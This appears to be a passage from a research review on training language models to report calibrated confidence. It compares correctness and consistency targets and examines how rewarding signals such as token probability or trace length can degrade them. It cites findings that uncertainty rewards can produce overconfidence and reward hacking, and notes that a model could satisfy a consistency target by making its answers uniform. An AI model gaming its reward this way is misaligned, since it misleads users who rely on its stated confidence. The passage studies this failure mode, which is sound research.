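|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.275 | 0.559 | 0.234 | 0.571 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.091 | 0.643 | 0.112 | 0.640 |
| Share of right samples | 0.089 | 0.642 | 0.106 | 0.667 |
| CogConf | 0.066 | 0.654 | 0.061 | 0.692 |

On new datasets, the consistency and correctness targets did about equally well on average for Llama, and the correctness target was slightly ahead for Mistral. Yax and colleagues' results suggest a reason. If a model trained on correctness still reports confidence that tracks its consistency on unfamiliar questions, both targets should produce similar reports there. But the results varied widely between datasets. On sports questions, Mistral's calibration error was 0.184 with the correctness target and 0.081 with the consistency target (semantic entropy),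 while on ScienceQA the errors were 0.063 and 0.156, respectively.

Correctness is therefore the better training target when a developer has graded answers to similar questions. Without them, training for consistency can still produce confidence reports that carry over to new subjects, but users need to know that a high number means the model gives that answer consistently. All of these results come from open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and only Damani and colleagues had their model reason at length before stating its confidence.

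### Rewarding the signal itself

Training a model to state confidence that matches a signal, such as its token probabilities or the length of its reasoning trace, is different from rewarding the signal itself. A developer might reward short traces to save compute, or high token probabilities because confident answers tend to be right. Either reward could weaken the signal's connection to correctness. Suppose right answers have an average token probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6. Rewarding high probability regardless of correctness could push both averages to 0.99, and the probability would no longer help identify wrong answers. Similarly, a model rewarded for short traces might stop early on hard questions, where a long trace would have been a sign that the answer might be wrong.

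No study seems to have rewarded a model for short traces and then measured whether trace length still predicts its errors. Devic and colleagues ran a related experiment on the length bias in GRPO, but they removed a side effect of the algorithm and never rewarded traces for being short.

There is some indirect evidence for other signals. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues in which rewards based on a model's internal signals improved performance at first but could make it worse as training continued. A decline in performance doesn't establish that the signal became a worse guide to correct answers. *UCPO* reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for uncertainty can lead to overconfidence and to reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to encourage. It traces both problems to a bias in how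 training compares confident and uncertain responses, and corrects the bias by scoring the two groups separately.

Rewarding a model for stating confidence that matches a signal can also change the signal. Liu and colleagues' models could earn the reward by reporting their consistency more accurately or by changing how consistent their answers were. If a model gave the same answer every time and always stated 100%, its confidence would match its consistency perfectly. Yax and colleagues avoided this by taking their targets from the original model, which training left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also fixed their targets in advance, but their training then changed the answers.

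In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, consistency came to predict correct answers better, as shown by a lower Brier score for both models. This doesn't show what happens when a signal is the only thing rewarded, because the training also rewarded right answers and calibration. For Llama, the score improved less with metacognitive feedback than without it, so the additional emphasis on matching consistency may have limited the improvement.

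Liu and colleagues' comparison of training data shows that a model's confidence can score well even when its answers have become less accurate. In their main experiments, they trained on the 2,000 questions for which a model had rated its own hedging highest or lowest. When they chose the questions at random instead, Qwen3-8B still reached an agreement of 0.76, and its Brier score fell to 0.18, slightly better than in the main experiment. But its accuracy dropped from 55% to 23%. Assigning a confidence of 23% to every answer would have given the same Brier score.
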